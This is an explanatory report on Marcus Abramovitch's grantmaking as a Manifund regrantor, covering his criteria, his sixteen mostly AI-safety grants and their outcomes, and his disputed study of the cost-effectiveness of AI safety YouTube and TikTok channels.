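# Marcus Abramovitch's grants as a Manifund regrantor

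## What does a Manifund regrantor do, and how does Marcus Abramovitch choose grants?

Marcus Abramovitch is a trader and former professional poker player who distributes other people's money through Manifund, a US charity. Manifund gives budgets to people it trusts, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to fund. Abramovitch has been a regrantor since 2023. By November 2026 he had made sixteen grants worth about $198,000, most of them to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of Manifund's regrantors work in that field, but Abramovitch has never had a research career in it, and he has written more than once that he cannot judge the research he funds. His grants are therefore relevant to donors who need to know how far good judgment of people can replace knowledge of the subject.

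### How regranting works

Regrantors give away money that donors supply. When the program launched in 2023, one anonymous donor gave $1.5 million of a pool of about $2 million, which Manifund split among fourteen regrantors in budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Donors can pick particular regrantors or let Manifund divide the money, and Manifund asks them for an extra 5% towards its running costs. They can't veto individual grants, because Manifund thinks the back-and-forth would take up everyone's time and barely improve the choices.

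The regrantor then looks for something to fund, either among the proposals on Manifund's public site or by approaching someone who hasn't asked for money. The regrantor and the potential recipient usually talk. A regrantor who decides to give writes a grant rationale, a public note that explains the reasons for the grant, any reservations, how they chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. Manifund checks that the project is legal and fits its charitable purpose, then releases the money. It can block any grant but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. It bars donations to political campaigns and looks more closely at regrantors who fund their own projects. Manifund said in 2025 that the process can take less than a week from recommendation to money in the bank.

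The programme is small. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by July 2026. The average regrantor had given about $232,000, slightly more than Abramovitch. The FTX Future Fund, which pioneered the model before the crypto exchange behind it collapsed, gave out around $100 million in six months.

Manifund lets one person choose grants instead of a committee, partly for speed and partly because committees can screen out unusual proposals. In a comment under Manifund's launch announcement, Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an established funder of AI safety work, said that the fund's members score each proposal and fund those above a certain average. A project that one member loves and four find strange will fail that vote. Manifund wants to fund such projects because it believes in hits-based giving,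 which means making many risky grants in the expectation that a few large successes will outweigh the failures.

In 2026 Manifund also argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because almost anyone with the right contacts knows of a few good opportunities that the professionals have missed. This is plausible for the first few grants, but less so once a regrantor has exhausted their contacts. It also assumes that the regrantor knows something the professionals don't.

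Gooen liked the programme but thought he did his own best grantmaking in a team. He also warned that regrantors might fail to spend their budgets. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that teamwork has drawbacks too, and that for grants below perhaps $20,000 he would rather move fast. Only two of Abramovitch's sixteen grants have been larger than that. Spending did start slowly. A week after the launch, Manifund had committed only about $70,000 across six large grants. It suspected that its regrantors, all volunteers, were busy, and that some were waiting for others to go first.

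### A trader's criteria

Abramovitch has been a chemistry PhD student, a professional poker player and a managing partner of AltX, a crypto hedge fund with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He earns to give, meaning he works in a high-paying job in order to donate. Animal welfare is one of his main causes. He was also a top trader on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet on future events. The blog Astral Codex Ten listed him among the holders of Manifold's leaderboard records, in a passage preserved on the wiki page *Marcus Abramovich*.

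Abramovitch is less alarmed about AI than many people who fund AI safety. In a forum comment, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving within the year at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if it did arrive at no more than 10%. He still considers AI risk one of the most important things to work on.

Manifund gave Abramovitch a $100,000 grant budget in 2023, in two halves, and another $100,000 in 2025. He was an unusual choice in 2025, because Manifund introduced that year's regrantors as experts in AI safety, and he was not among the first ten it named. But he fits some of its other criteria rather well. It wanted people with good taste in projects and people, at least five hours a month for the job, and knowledge of areas that other funders overlook. It compared the work to angel investing and gave its regrantors the usual advice of angel investors, which is to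 back people over projects.

That advice is also central to Abramovitch's approach. On his Manifund profile, he argues that very smart people with the right values and proper incentives are a better bet than a good starting idea. He also says he will fund people in his network whom he knows to be capable and well-intentioned, even when he can't properly assess their research or progress. He may therefore fund an impressive person whose plan is half-formed, but he probably won't fund someone who doesn't impress him, even if their plan is sound.

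He also prefers direct work to preparation, because he thinks people learn more by working on a problem than by theorising about it. His profile says he would rather fund work on detecting deception in AI systems than a person who wants to train for AI safety research, an organisation that teaches such people, or one that promotes AI governance. It also says he would rather pay a group to build refuges on islands than pay someone to do research on a laptop for a year.

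He explains his remaining two criteria in less detail. He thinks EA exaggerates the ways a grant could do harm and has become far too timid as a result, so he is open to ambitious and unusual projects. He is also wary of bad incentives. A comment he posted on the website of Manifund, which Manifold's founders had set up, best shows what he means. He called the LTFF's grant to Manifold one of the worst the fund had ever made, because Manifold was a private company that already had investors.

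The criteria can conflict. For example, a talented person who wants to spend a year working on a laptop may meet one but not another. In the summer of 2023, Abramovitch wrote that funders should be wary of paying independent researchers, with "rare exceptions", until organisations such as Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, were fully funded. That same summer he gave $25,000, half of what he then had to grant, to a single independent researcher.

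### What he turned down

Regrantors usually leave no record of the proposals they turn down, but Abramovitch often comments on those he doesn't fund. In late 2023, a law student posted *Seeking short term grant to finance career transition* on Manifund's site. The student had deferred the last year of law school, had interviews for two AI policy-related jobs, and wanted two months' living costs to avoid having to take a job in commercial law. Abramovitch suggested a six-month loan. This made sense because if either job came through, the student would start earning a salary in February and could repay the money, which could then go to someone else. If neither did, the student would be left with a debt and no savings, and someone facing that risk may well take the law job to be safe. Abramovitch also asked for a reference they might have in common, or for the student's connection to EA or AI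 policy. The request is natural for someone who bets on people, but it puts applicants from outside his circles at a disadvantage.

He likes paying for degrees even less. In the week after the launch, he posted in Manifund's chat thirteen reasons why EA funders should avoid it, and Manifund reported the argument that followed in its newsletter. His position follows from his criteria, since a degree is far from direct work.

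He questioned the founder of a proposed new fund more closely. *The AI Safety Research Fund*, a 2025 Manifund proposal by Jaeson Booker, a software engineer and AI safety researcher, sought $25,000 in first pledges for a charity that would raise money outside the usual EA circles and grant it to AI safety projects. Abramovitch asked which gaps existing funders had left, what urgent work lacked money, and which donors Booker was talking to who would give to AI safety but weren't doing so yet.

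In reply, Booker pointed to established groups that had struggled for funds, including Apart Research, which helps newcomers around the world carry out and publish AI safety research. He also complained of slow decisions and sudden drops in funding. He had in mind donors who were wealthy but not billionaires, along with a grassroots campaign, but he named nobody. The Apart example later supported Abramovitch's side, because in June 2025 four of Manifund's regrantors gave Apart about $115,000 through an existing channel. Booker's complaint about delays is harder to dismiss, and Manifund makes much the same complaint when it argues for regranting. But two people who know the field far better than Abramovitch had doubts similar to his. Neel Nanda, who researches AI safety at Google DeepMind, asked what evidence there was that Booker would choose better than the donors themselves. Ryan Kidd,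 who runs the research training programme MATS, said he would rather see an existing fund grow. Booker also planned to give his first grants to people who had just finished training programmes, a group near the bottom of Abramovitch's list.

Abramovitch refused other proposals more gently. He thought covering a PhD student's medical expenses was a really good idea, but passed because he wanted to do other things more. When CEEALAR, a hostel for people working on EA projects, needed a new roof, he said he would generally support the hostel over independent researchers and promised to consider the request if he had money left. When someone proposed a searchable directory of everyone in AI safety in 2026, he sent them to Gooen and offered to fund a continuation of what Gooen had already built.

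Little of this requires technical knowledge. A trader can ask whether a loan would work as well as a gift, whether a company already has investors, and whether someone else has built the same thing. He can do this as well as a scientist can, and perhaps more readily, but it gets difficult when he approves a grant.

### "A very good judge of people"

That is how Abramovitch describes himself on his profile, and his method depends on it. He judges proposals fairly quickly. He reads the proposal, asks for a call, talks for between 45 minutes and two hours, and looks at who else vouches for the applicant. In his notes, he dwells on how smart people are and how clearly they explain themselves. He wrote that one applicant had far surpassed many of his "informal 'tests'", but he didn't describe the tests.

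His earlier careers are some evidence that he judges well under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that he judges people well. A poker player sees thousands of hands and learns the result of most of them within minutes, and a bettor on a prediction market mostly judges events, whereas a grantmaker sees a handful of cases and waits years for the results. Manifund renewed his budget, and its *Find funding fast* reports that the organisers of a new $1 million AI safety round recruited him in 2026 as one of three initial reviewers. These decisions show that people who have watched him think well of him, but they don't establish how good his judgement is, because one or two famous successes would be enough to produce that opinion.

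The results of the grants would be weak evidence of whether Abramovitch is an excellent judge. Suppose an ordinary funder's grants succeed three times in ten and an excellent judge's succeed five times in ten. Over sixteen grants, the excellent judge would be about four times as likely as the ordinary funder to have eight successes, but less than twice as likely to have seven, and six would point slightly towards the ordinary funder. The conclusion could therefore depend on how a reader classed two grants. The reader would also have to ask whether the recipients would have done just as well without the money. Judging the record is even harder under hits-based giving, because a single huge success may matter more than the other fifteen grants put together.

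Better evidence would require records that he could keep but mostly hasn't. He could publish a list of the people he interviewed and declined, so that others could compare their later careers with those of the people he backed. He could also attach a probability to each grant rationale. He came close in 2023, when he wrote that he would bet on Apollo outperforming most grants per dollar within two years, though he admitted that this would be very hard to pin down. And he could mark the cases where his impression went against the experts' endorsements, because when he and a respected researcher both like an applicant, a good result is weak evidence about which of them is the better judge.

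One argument for judging the person is that a regrantor may have private information about them. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review Jesse Richardson wrote for Manifund, gives the example of Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who backed a team led by someone he had mentored. Hubinger understood the research and had seen the team's leader do research, so he knew things no committee could have learned from the application. Abramovitch gave the same project $10,000 but wrote that he was not equipped to judge the theory behind it.

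An exchange about hiring on the EA Forum suggests the same thing. Another user had written that departing from a formal hiring process had gone well only with people he had already worked with extensively. Abramovitch asked whether this supported using one's network to hire people one knows to be good. It probably does, but it offers much less support for choosing a stranger after a 45-minute call.

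A funder who can't judge the research has no good way to tell an able person on a promising path from an equally able person on a dead end, since both will be articulate. He may even favour a fluent applicant over a better scientist who explains things badly. He can rely on experts' judgement, as Abramovitch often does. That is sensible for a small grant, though a project that experts support is more likely to have found the money anyway. Abramovitch says he may also be unable to assess the progress of the people he funds, so he depends on others to tell him whether a grant has gone well.

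## What did Abramovitch fund, and what came of it?

Abramovitch has spent almost all of both of his $100,000 budgets. He made eight grants worth $98,949 from the first and returned the other $1,051. He made eight more from the second, worth about $99,110. The median grant was about $10,000. In late November 2026 he had another $32,500 to give, most of it from a later top-up by Manifund.

The sixteen grants appear below in order of payment. A dash means that the outcome is left open, not that the project failed or went unreported.

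| Date | Purpose | Amount | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Steering language models with brain data | $15,000 | Not begun months later, for lack of further money |
| July 2023 | Joseph Bloom's independent research | $25,000 | Slow start, change of topic, then widely used tools |
| August 2023 | Six-month study of how structure forms in neural networks | $10,000 | Became Timaeus, which merged into Resolution in 2026 |
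| August 2023 | Forecasting the effects of AI policies | $9,000 | — |
| August 2023 | Apollo Research, tests for deception in AI | $9,999 | Grew to about forty people and tests models for leading companies |
| Winter 2023–24 | Kunvar Thaman's research on language models | $8,500 | Still marked active in December 2025 |
| Winter 2023–24 | Lawrence Chan's exploratory alignment research | $4,800 | Closing report filed |
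| Winter 2023–24 | Experiments on how to present EA to the public | $16,650 | Team posted updates |
| May 2025 | *Making God*, a documentary on AI risk | $5,000 | — |
| August 2025 | Videos on free speech in the UK | $7,500 | — |
| September 2025 | Research on AI scams aimed at older people | $10,000 | — |
| Autumn 2025 | Measuring the cost-effectiveness of AI safety content | $5,000 | — |
| November 2025 | CaML, training AI to care about animals | $20,000 | Paper and public benchmark |
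| December 2025 | Isolating weapons knowledge in language models | $24,110 | Fully funded; no results posted a year later |
| December 2025 | YouTube channel on progress studies | $20,000 | — |
| June 2026 | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $7,500 | — |

About three quarters of the first budget went to technical research. In the second, technical research and media each got about 45%, and the scam project got the rest. These categories are this report's own, and some grants could be classified differently. If the $5,000 study of AI safety content were not counted as media, the media share would be 40%. If the scam project were counted as technical research, that share would rise to 55%. But even if the experiments on presenting EA count as media, media took only 17% of the first budget, so its share still rose. Abramovitch gave a reason for the shift when he funded *Making God* in 2025,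 writing that telling the general public about AI seemed to him the most valuable thing that others were neglecting.

### Joseph Bloom

The largest grant, $25,000, paid Joseph Bloom to work independently on interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside neural networks. Abramovitch had good evidence for this choice, mostly from other people. Neel Nanda had ranked Bloom first in a pool of applications and said many people wanted to hire him. Bloom also helped maintain TransformerLens, a leading software package for the field, and taught on a training programme. Abramovitch's one reservation was that Bloom might do better in a team, where he would have mentors. A second donor matched the grant, bringing the total to $50,000, which Abramovitch thought would put Bloom at ease for six months.

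Bloom originally studied small models that had learned to move around simple grid worlds, hoping to learn how they represent goals. After about four months, he reported that the work had gone more slowly than he had expected and that he couldn't claim to have moved the field forward much. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. So he asked to switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique that breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts, many of which a person can recognise, and his two main funders agreed.

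After the switch, Bloom wrote his own software for training the autoencoders and released a set for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Manifund credits the grant with SAE Lens, the library that grew out of that software, and with Bloom's part in Gemma Scope, a similar project with Google DeepMind. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Abramovitch rated the grant "10/10" in the winter of 2023–24, around the time Bloom was writing that frank report. Anyone judging only the plan would have rated it much lower. The case supports backing people over projects, because a funder who had held Bloom to his proposal would have paid for more months of a weak idea. It is weaker evidence of Abramovitch's own ability to spot talent, since Nanda picked Bloom out first and then supervised the new work. Lightspeed also funded Bloom for another six months and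 deserves some of the credit for the later tools. Bloom might well have stayed in the field without Abramovitch. DeepMind had turned him down around that time, but if Nanda was right, others would have hired him.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

In August 2023, Abramovitch gave $10,000 to four researchers who wanted to study how neural networks develop during training. Most interpretability research examines networks that have already been trained. The group suspected that a network's internal structure forms in sudden jumps during training, and that a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory could describe these jumps. In their Manifund proposal, they asked for six months to test whether the idea was viable. They had no other funding yet.

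Abramovitch thought the field should try a range of approaches, and these researchers were cheap to fund. If the theory was right, he wrote, a lot of knowledge from physics and chemistry would apply directly. He was impressed by how clearly Jesse Hoogland explained his ideas and by how smart Stan van Wingerden was. His reservations were that he couldn't judge the theory and that the team didn't seem to have thought about what to do if it succeeded. He also disclosed that he might hire van Wingerden as a consultant for his own business.

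The team launched as Timaeus that October and soon received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large funder of AI safety. Abramovitch then ruled out giving it more of Manifund's money for the time being. In 2025 Timaeus received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In June 2026 it announced it was merging into Resolution, which had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

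Manifund (2026) estimates what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate of return, the four regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting programme has cost. Abramovitch supplied 7% of the $143,000, so his share would be about $530,000, well over twice the total of his sixteen grants.

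The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on some generous assumptions. Investors earn a return when a company's valuation rises, and you can't calculate a valuation from the amount raised without knowing what fraction of the company was sold. Manifund treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each time. But it leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes as a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds would have cut the 2023 donors' stake to 51% of its original size (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and their return would be about 27-fold.

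Timaeus's 20% share of the credit for Resolution is also a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but acknowledges that much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI. The return is 133-fold if Timaeus deserves half the credit and 13-fold if it deserves 5%.

Even a perfect version of this calculation would measure money raised, a poor proxy for safety gained. A startup's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, while a grant is money a foundation spends in the hope that the research will be useful. Manifund's formula would still give 53 if Resolution's research turned out to be worthless and the $160 million were wasted.

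There is less evidence about the research itself. In a later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus wrote that the work Manifund funded in 2023 had validated its approach, but this is the team's own assessment. That application, which Abramovitch didn't fund, proposed four projects for $670,000 and raised $80,680. According to Timaeus's closing report on Manifund, *Final update and close-out* (2026), two of the projects contributed to published papers. The team didn't build the third, a backdoor detector, though someone else completed a similar project, and it never did the fourth.

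Manifund also has a stake in the 53-fold figure, which it repeats in its fundraising appeal for the 2026 programme. With hindsight, it picked Timaeus as possibly the best AI safety grant anyone made in 2023. Citing such a grant is a fair way to argue for hits-based giving, but it doesn't give donors reason to expect a similar result from the next $10,000.

Hoogland says the regrantors' money was the first that Timaeus received for research and let it start months earlier. The team had already applied to SFF, which paid a few months later, so Timaeus would probably have existed anyway. A few months may still matter a lot if AI is advancing quickly, and Abramovitch can claim about 7% of the credit for them. One reader of Manifund's post suggested a more modest reward for this kind of giving, in which a large funder repays the small funder who gave first. Abramovitch would then have had his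 $10,000 back to grant again.

### A small part of a large bill

Abramovitch often pays for only a fraction of a project, so much depends on what other funders give. Apollo Research already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before Manifund's regrantors gave anything. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 that June. Abramovitch's $9,999 arrived alongside gifts of $200,000 and $100,000.

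He believed Apollo had a very talented team working on the most important problem, and that it could become a centre for AI safety in Europe. He worried that it was expensive per person, and he couldn't see why the big funders didn't fund it fully. He also suspected that Apollo was raising as much as it could, when the movement as a whole might be better off if Apollo raised less.

He was right about the organisation. Apollo Research (2024) described testing models for leading AI companies before release and advising the companies on their safety policies. It has since grown from eight people to about forty. He had hoped it would be a non-profit and not a company that sells audits, but by 2026 it had a for-profit arm, a public benefit corporation, for which Manifund estimates it raised about $20 million. His grant was about 0.4% of Apollo's early funding, so Apollo would almost certainly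 have done the same without it. Manifund calls the grant less exciting than its other successes for that reason.

In *Activation vector steering with BCI*, Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple proposed to record people's brain activity in a scanner and look for a simple mathematical mapping from it to the internal activity of a language model. If they found one, developers might be able to steer a model towards a particular person's attitudes, or train it to judge outcomes more as people do. Abramovitch gave $15,000 towards the $244,000 budget to get the project started, and expected others to contribute. He wrote that he was betting far more on Thiergart, whom he found smart and articulate, than on the idea.

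Most of the others didn't follow. Thiergart raised about $30,000, an eighth of the budget. When Abramovitch asked for an update that winter, she told him that the project hadn't reached the minimum sum it needed, that work hadn't started, and that the money was in her account. She expected to decide by the end of March 2024 whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the funds. As of March 2026, the project's page had no later report.

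Abramovitch said he liked Thiergart's honesty and was still "bullish" on her. That's fair, since she can hardly run a brain-scanning study on an eighth of the money. But he made a mistake that he could have avoided without knowing any neuroscience. A seed grant works when a project can start small. This one couldn't, so he should have promised the $15,000 on condition that she reached the funding minimum. Instead, nearly a third of the money he then had available for grants sat idle.

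The weapons-knowledge grant was better designed in this respect. Krishna Patel, a research fellow at Anthropic, wanted to train language models to store what they learn about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in particular parts of the network, which a developer could then switch off. In *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, she reported a trial that used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. With its medical parts switched off, a 1.2-billion-parameter model did no better on medicine than one trained with 1/250,000 of the computing power. Its performance on other subjects barely fell. She could use $12,000, $75,000 or $150,000, and explained what each amount would pay for.

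Abramovitch talked to Patel for about 45 minutes, was very impressed, and gave her the rest of his available balance, $24,110. He had no major reservations and predicted that the grant would turn out like Bloom's. Two gifts of $2,500 each and one of $120,890 then brought her total to exactly $150,000. His support may have persuaded the large donor, whose name isn't public. But the size of that gift suggests the donor was willing to fill whatever gap remained, in which case Abramovitch mainly saved that person $24,110.

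By early December 2026 Patel had posted no results on the project's page, and no results paper by her seems to have appeared. Bloom, by contrast, had released his autoencoders within a year of his grant. Patel's idea still looks sound. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues used a related method to isolate knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and found that removal worked better in larger models. They thank Patel for useful conversations, but their project is separate from hers. Their results therefore support Abramovitch's choice of topic but show little about what his grant achieved.

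### A grant to an organisation he advises

Abramovitch's clearest conflict of interest is in his $20,000 grant to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which tries to make AI systems care about animals. He disclosed on Manifund's *CaML* page that he sits on CaML's board and had helped its director write the application. On the same page, CaML lists him as an advisory board member, with the description "Funder".

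He cares about the cause. In 2023 he had offered a shrimp welfare charity just $1, because donors had given Manifund's money for work on the long-term future. CaML let him serve both aims, and he wrote that he found it hard to imagine a good future in which AI doesn't value all sentient life. He listed no reservations. Manifund asks for disclosure, which is much better than silence but doesn't replace a second opinion. He had helped make the case that he then judged, and nobody at Manifund had the job of judging it again. It helps that another regrantor gave $10,000 and that outside funders had given more. CaML has since raised the full $57,000 it asked for.

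It also did what it had promised. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave language models extra training on about 3,000 synthetic documents that show compassionate reasoning. They report that the resulting model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, and that the effect held up better under further training. However, CaML helped write both the test and the training documents, so an outside group would need to repeat the result with other questions.

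CaML would probably have written the paper without the grant. It already had early results when it applied, and enough money to last until March 2026, the month it released the preprint. Abramovitch's money more plausibly spared the team some fundraising and paid for later work, including *HarvestBench*, in which Brazilek and four colleagues tested whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

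### The other ten grants

The $8,500 grant to Kunvar Thaman is the best test of Abramovitch's claim to judge people well. In most of the cases above, experts had vouched for the applicant or larger funders had contributed. Here Abramovitch relied on his own judgment. After many conversations with Thaman, he was convinced that Thaman was very smart in a way others might not notice. He expected the grant to produce about ten times as much interpretability research per dollar as he usually saw, though he worried that people who work alone without a mentor tend not to do well. Thaman had asked for $15,000 for *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders* and received only Abramovitch's $8,500. Manifund still marked the project as active two years later.

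He took much less risk on Lawrence Chan, whom two well-known researchers had endorsed. Abramovitch gave the last $4,800 of the $30,000 raised for Chan's project, *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*. Chan had been paying for the work himself, hoping someone would reimburse him, so some of it would have happened anyway. Chan later filed a closing report.

Abramovitch gave the remaining $16,650 of his first budget to experiments on how to present EA and concern for the long-term future. He didn't know the team and relied on people he trusted, chiefly the forecaster Peter Wildeford. He feared readers would put too much faith in the results. He had a similar worry about the $9,000 he gave for forecasting AI policies. He thought forecasting already received about ten times too much money, and that some forecasts merely attach numbers to guesses. He funded the work anyway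 because it was cheap and could inform real decisions.

The media grants in his second budget vary a good deal in how closely they relate to AI safety. *Making God* is directly about AI, and Tarbell supports journalists who cover it. He liked Tarbell's reporters but worried that it wanted to grow too fast and hadn't been very cost-effective, though he admitted that he hadn't done many calculations. The videos on free speech in the UK have little to do with AI. He defended them by arguing that humanity needs open debate to arrive at good values.

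The $20,000 grant for a YouTube channel may even have set back AI safety work. The channel's founder, Justin, was writing scripts for an AI safety channel that had grown very quickly, and Abramovitch acknowledged that the grant would take him away from it. Abramovitch answered that people should generally work on what they want to work on. That is a reasonable view of careers, but it isn't a reason for a donor to pay for the move.

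The scam project is easier to defend because its results would be easy to measure. Abramovitch hoped its founder would train a model to spot scam emails, then compare how many people clicked on them with and without the model. He wanted similar evidence about videos, and in autumn 2025 he gave $5,000 towards measuring what AI safety content achieves for its cost.

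## How does Abramovitch measure cost-effectiveness, and do his estimates hold up?

Abramovitch chooses people largely on his impressions of them, but he thinks AI safety donors think too little about what their money buys. He made that case in 2025, first in an argument about TikTok clips and then in a study of YouTube channels. In 2026 he used it to criticize an entire field.

### The TikTok dispute

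In August 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a documentary maker and former machine learning engineer, asked for $40,000 to post clips about AI on TikTok and YouTube for twenty weeks. Most of the clips were excerpts from other people's interviews. In his proposal, *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel to Reach Tens of Millions*, he forecast between 6.5 million and 10 million views. At 10 million views, each thousand would cost $4, compared with the $5 to $15 he quoted for TikTok advertising.

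Abramovitch objected to the pay Trazzi wanted, $2,000 a week or about $100,000 a year, because he doubted that posting one to three clips a day was a full-time job. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good moments and another two or three editing. He had also underpaid himself on an earlier film, drawing about two months' salary for eight or nine months' work, and didn't want to do that again.

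This didn't satisfy Abramovitch, who said he applied two tests to a grant. The first is impact per dollar, and he was unsure how the clips would do on it. The second is cost to reproduce, or what someone cheaper would charge for the same work. He was confident about this one, and thought students, or EAs in poorer countries, could deliver four or five times the impact for the same money. He also thought charities shouldn't have to match the most a person could earn elsewhere.

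Trazzi replied that a replacement would need months to build an audience and might never manage it, and that few people understand both AI and short-form editing. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, sided with Trazzi, saying that a video 10% better than its rivals may get ten times the views. Abramovitch accepted that he would have to pay for a warm-up period, but still thought the average interested EA could learn the job.

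Who was right depends on how often replacements would fail, which nobody knew. If a replacement costs a fifth as much but only one in five finds an audience, the saving disappears. Abramovitch could have tested this for $12,000, not much more than his median grant, by funding three students for ten weeks at a fifth of Trazzi's rate.

Austin Chen of Manifund gave Trazzi a small sum. Chen suspected that EA should pay people a lot more, and was happy to see the grant partly as a late reward for the documentary. He also doubted that donors need to agree on one right answer about cost-effectiveness, and preferred that people run many experiments, each funded by whoever believed in it. He himself worried that clips of existing interviews might not add much.

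Trazzi later reported 5 million views in the first four weeks, two and a half times his best-case rate, at $1.60 per thousand. One clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, accounted for 1.2 million of them. The channel did better than he had promised, but the figures don't show whether a student would have done as well.

Abramovitch had helped to fund Joseph Bloom at the same annual rate in 2023, so his complaint wasn't really about the size of the salary. Bloom would have been much harder to replace, so the two decisions are consistent if you accept that clipping interviews is easy.

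### A GiveWell for AI safety

A donor can use cost to reproduce to judge whether a project is overpriced, but not whether it is worth doing at any price. Abramovitch needed a unit of impact to judge that. He proposed one in September 2025 in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, written after some weeks of work with Chen. He modeled his approach on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that readers can enter their own assumptions. He began with YouTube because its numbers were the easiest to get.

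The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), and the score is the number of these a channel produces per dollar:

QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10. An audience made up solely of the US president might count as a billion.
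- **Qf** is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. If you would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 1/4.
- **Qm** is how far the evaluator agrees with the message. It runs from 1, for the message they most want to spread, to −1, for its exact opposite.

Abramovitch collected views and video lengths with a script and asked creators for their own viewing data. Where he had no viewing data, he assumed that people watch 33% of a video. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at a rate the creator suggested, because otherwise creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Counting it is the right way to measure the resources a project uses, though a donor may care more about what the next dollar buys.

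He also subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs. This works badly for channels that nearly support themselves, as he admitted. He estimated that the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* cost $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so its score depends on the $250,000 difference. If he had valued the host's time at $50,000 less per year, the score would have been two thirds higher.

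Good channels came out at roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch compared this with buying attention directly. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting videos on YouTube about 8. A Super Bowl advert would also buy about 8, or 24 if you triple the value of a mostly American audience. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

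The gap looks huge partly because most of these comparisons set weighted minutes against unweighted ones. For example, Abramovitch estimated that viewers had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's channel, at a cost of $1 million (ten years at $100,000 a year). That is about 32 minutes per dollar, four times what YouTube promotion buys. The study then applied an overall quality weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar, so the weight accounts for more of Miles's lead than the viewing does.

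### When the creators checked the numbers

Miles had missed Abramovitch's messages and saw the estimate only after it was public. He replied on the EA Forum that he had received about $300,000 in total and that his channel's real watch time was 46.4 million minutes. The study had also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, which he said added another 97.3 million minutes. He calculated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15.

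The viewing figures for his own channel are hard to dispute, but the costs are not. Chen pointed out that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up while funding himself. Under the study's own rule that belongs in the total, although $100,000 a year was only a ballpark figure. Miles's calculation also adds Computerphile's audience without adding any of Computerphile's costs. The result, in unweighted minutes per dollar, depends heavily on which of these choices you accept:

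| Viewing counted | Cost of $1 million | Cost of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles's own channel | 46 | 155 |
| His channel and Computerphile | 144 | 479 |

The original estimate was 32, so the correction could be anything from one and a half times to fifteen times.

Trazzi found a similar problem with the study's figure for his TikTok channel, which was 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. His own data gave 160, even using the $26,000 cost that Abramovitch insisted on, which covered thirteen weeks of work rather than only the four since the grant. Trazzi also noticed that the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used 17 million views from the institute's whole channel, although the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch conceded that this entry involved the most guesswork.

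Trazzi complained that he had offered to help and suggested a delay, but Abramovitch had refused. Abramovitch said he had asked Trazzi directly for viewer-minutes, received views and estimated the rest. Chen defended publishing early, saying that he and Abramovitch together had about a quarter of one full-time job for the project and preferred to take corrections in public. The corrections came quickly, but the study ranked named people who compete for the same donations, and it would have been fairer to let them check their entries first.

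### What is a minute worth?

Even with better data, viewer-minutes might be the wrong thing to count. Michael Dickens, an EA writer, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. When he ranked the study's channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had 36, and Miles had 7.

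Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video, and that value grows only slightly more slowly than viewing time. He said he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes, but wasn't sure about four million. If he would be indifferent at five million, he values an hour as much as 20 two-minute videos, but his formula assumes 30. Dickens suggested a logarithmic scale, on which an hour would be worth about six. The choice of scale largely determines whether a donor should pay for podcasts or clips.

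Advertising prices offer some outside evidence. Spartz says a short-form view earns 10 to 100 times less than a long-form one, which supports Abramovitch. But Spartz earned about $4 per thousand views on a ten-minute video and $7 on a forty-minute one, so four times the length brought in only 75% more per view. In any case, advertisers want sales, and a viewer who buys headphones after a podcast may be no more likely to change career.

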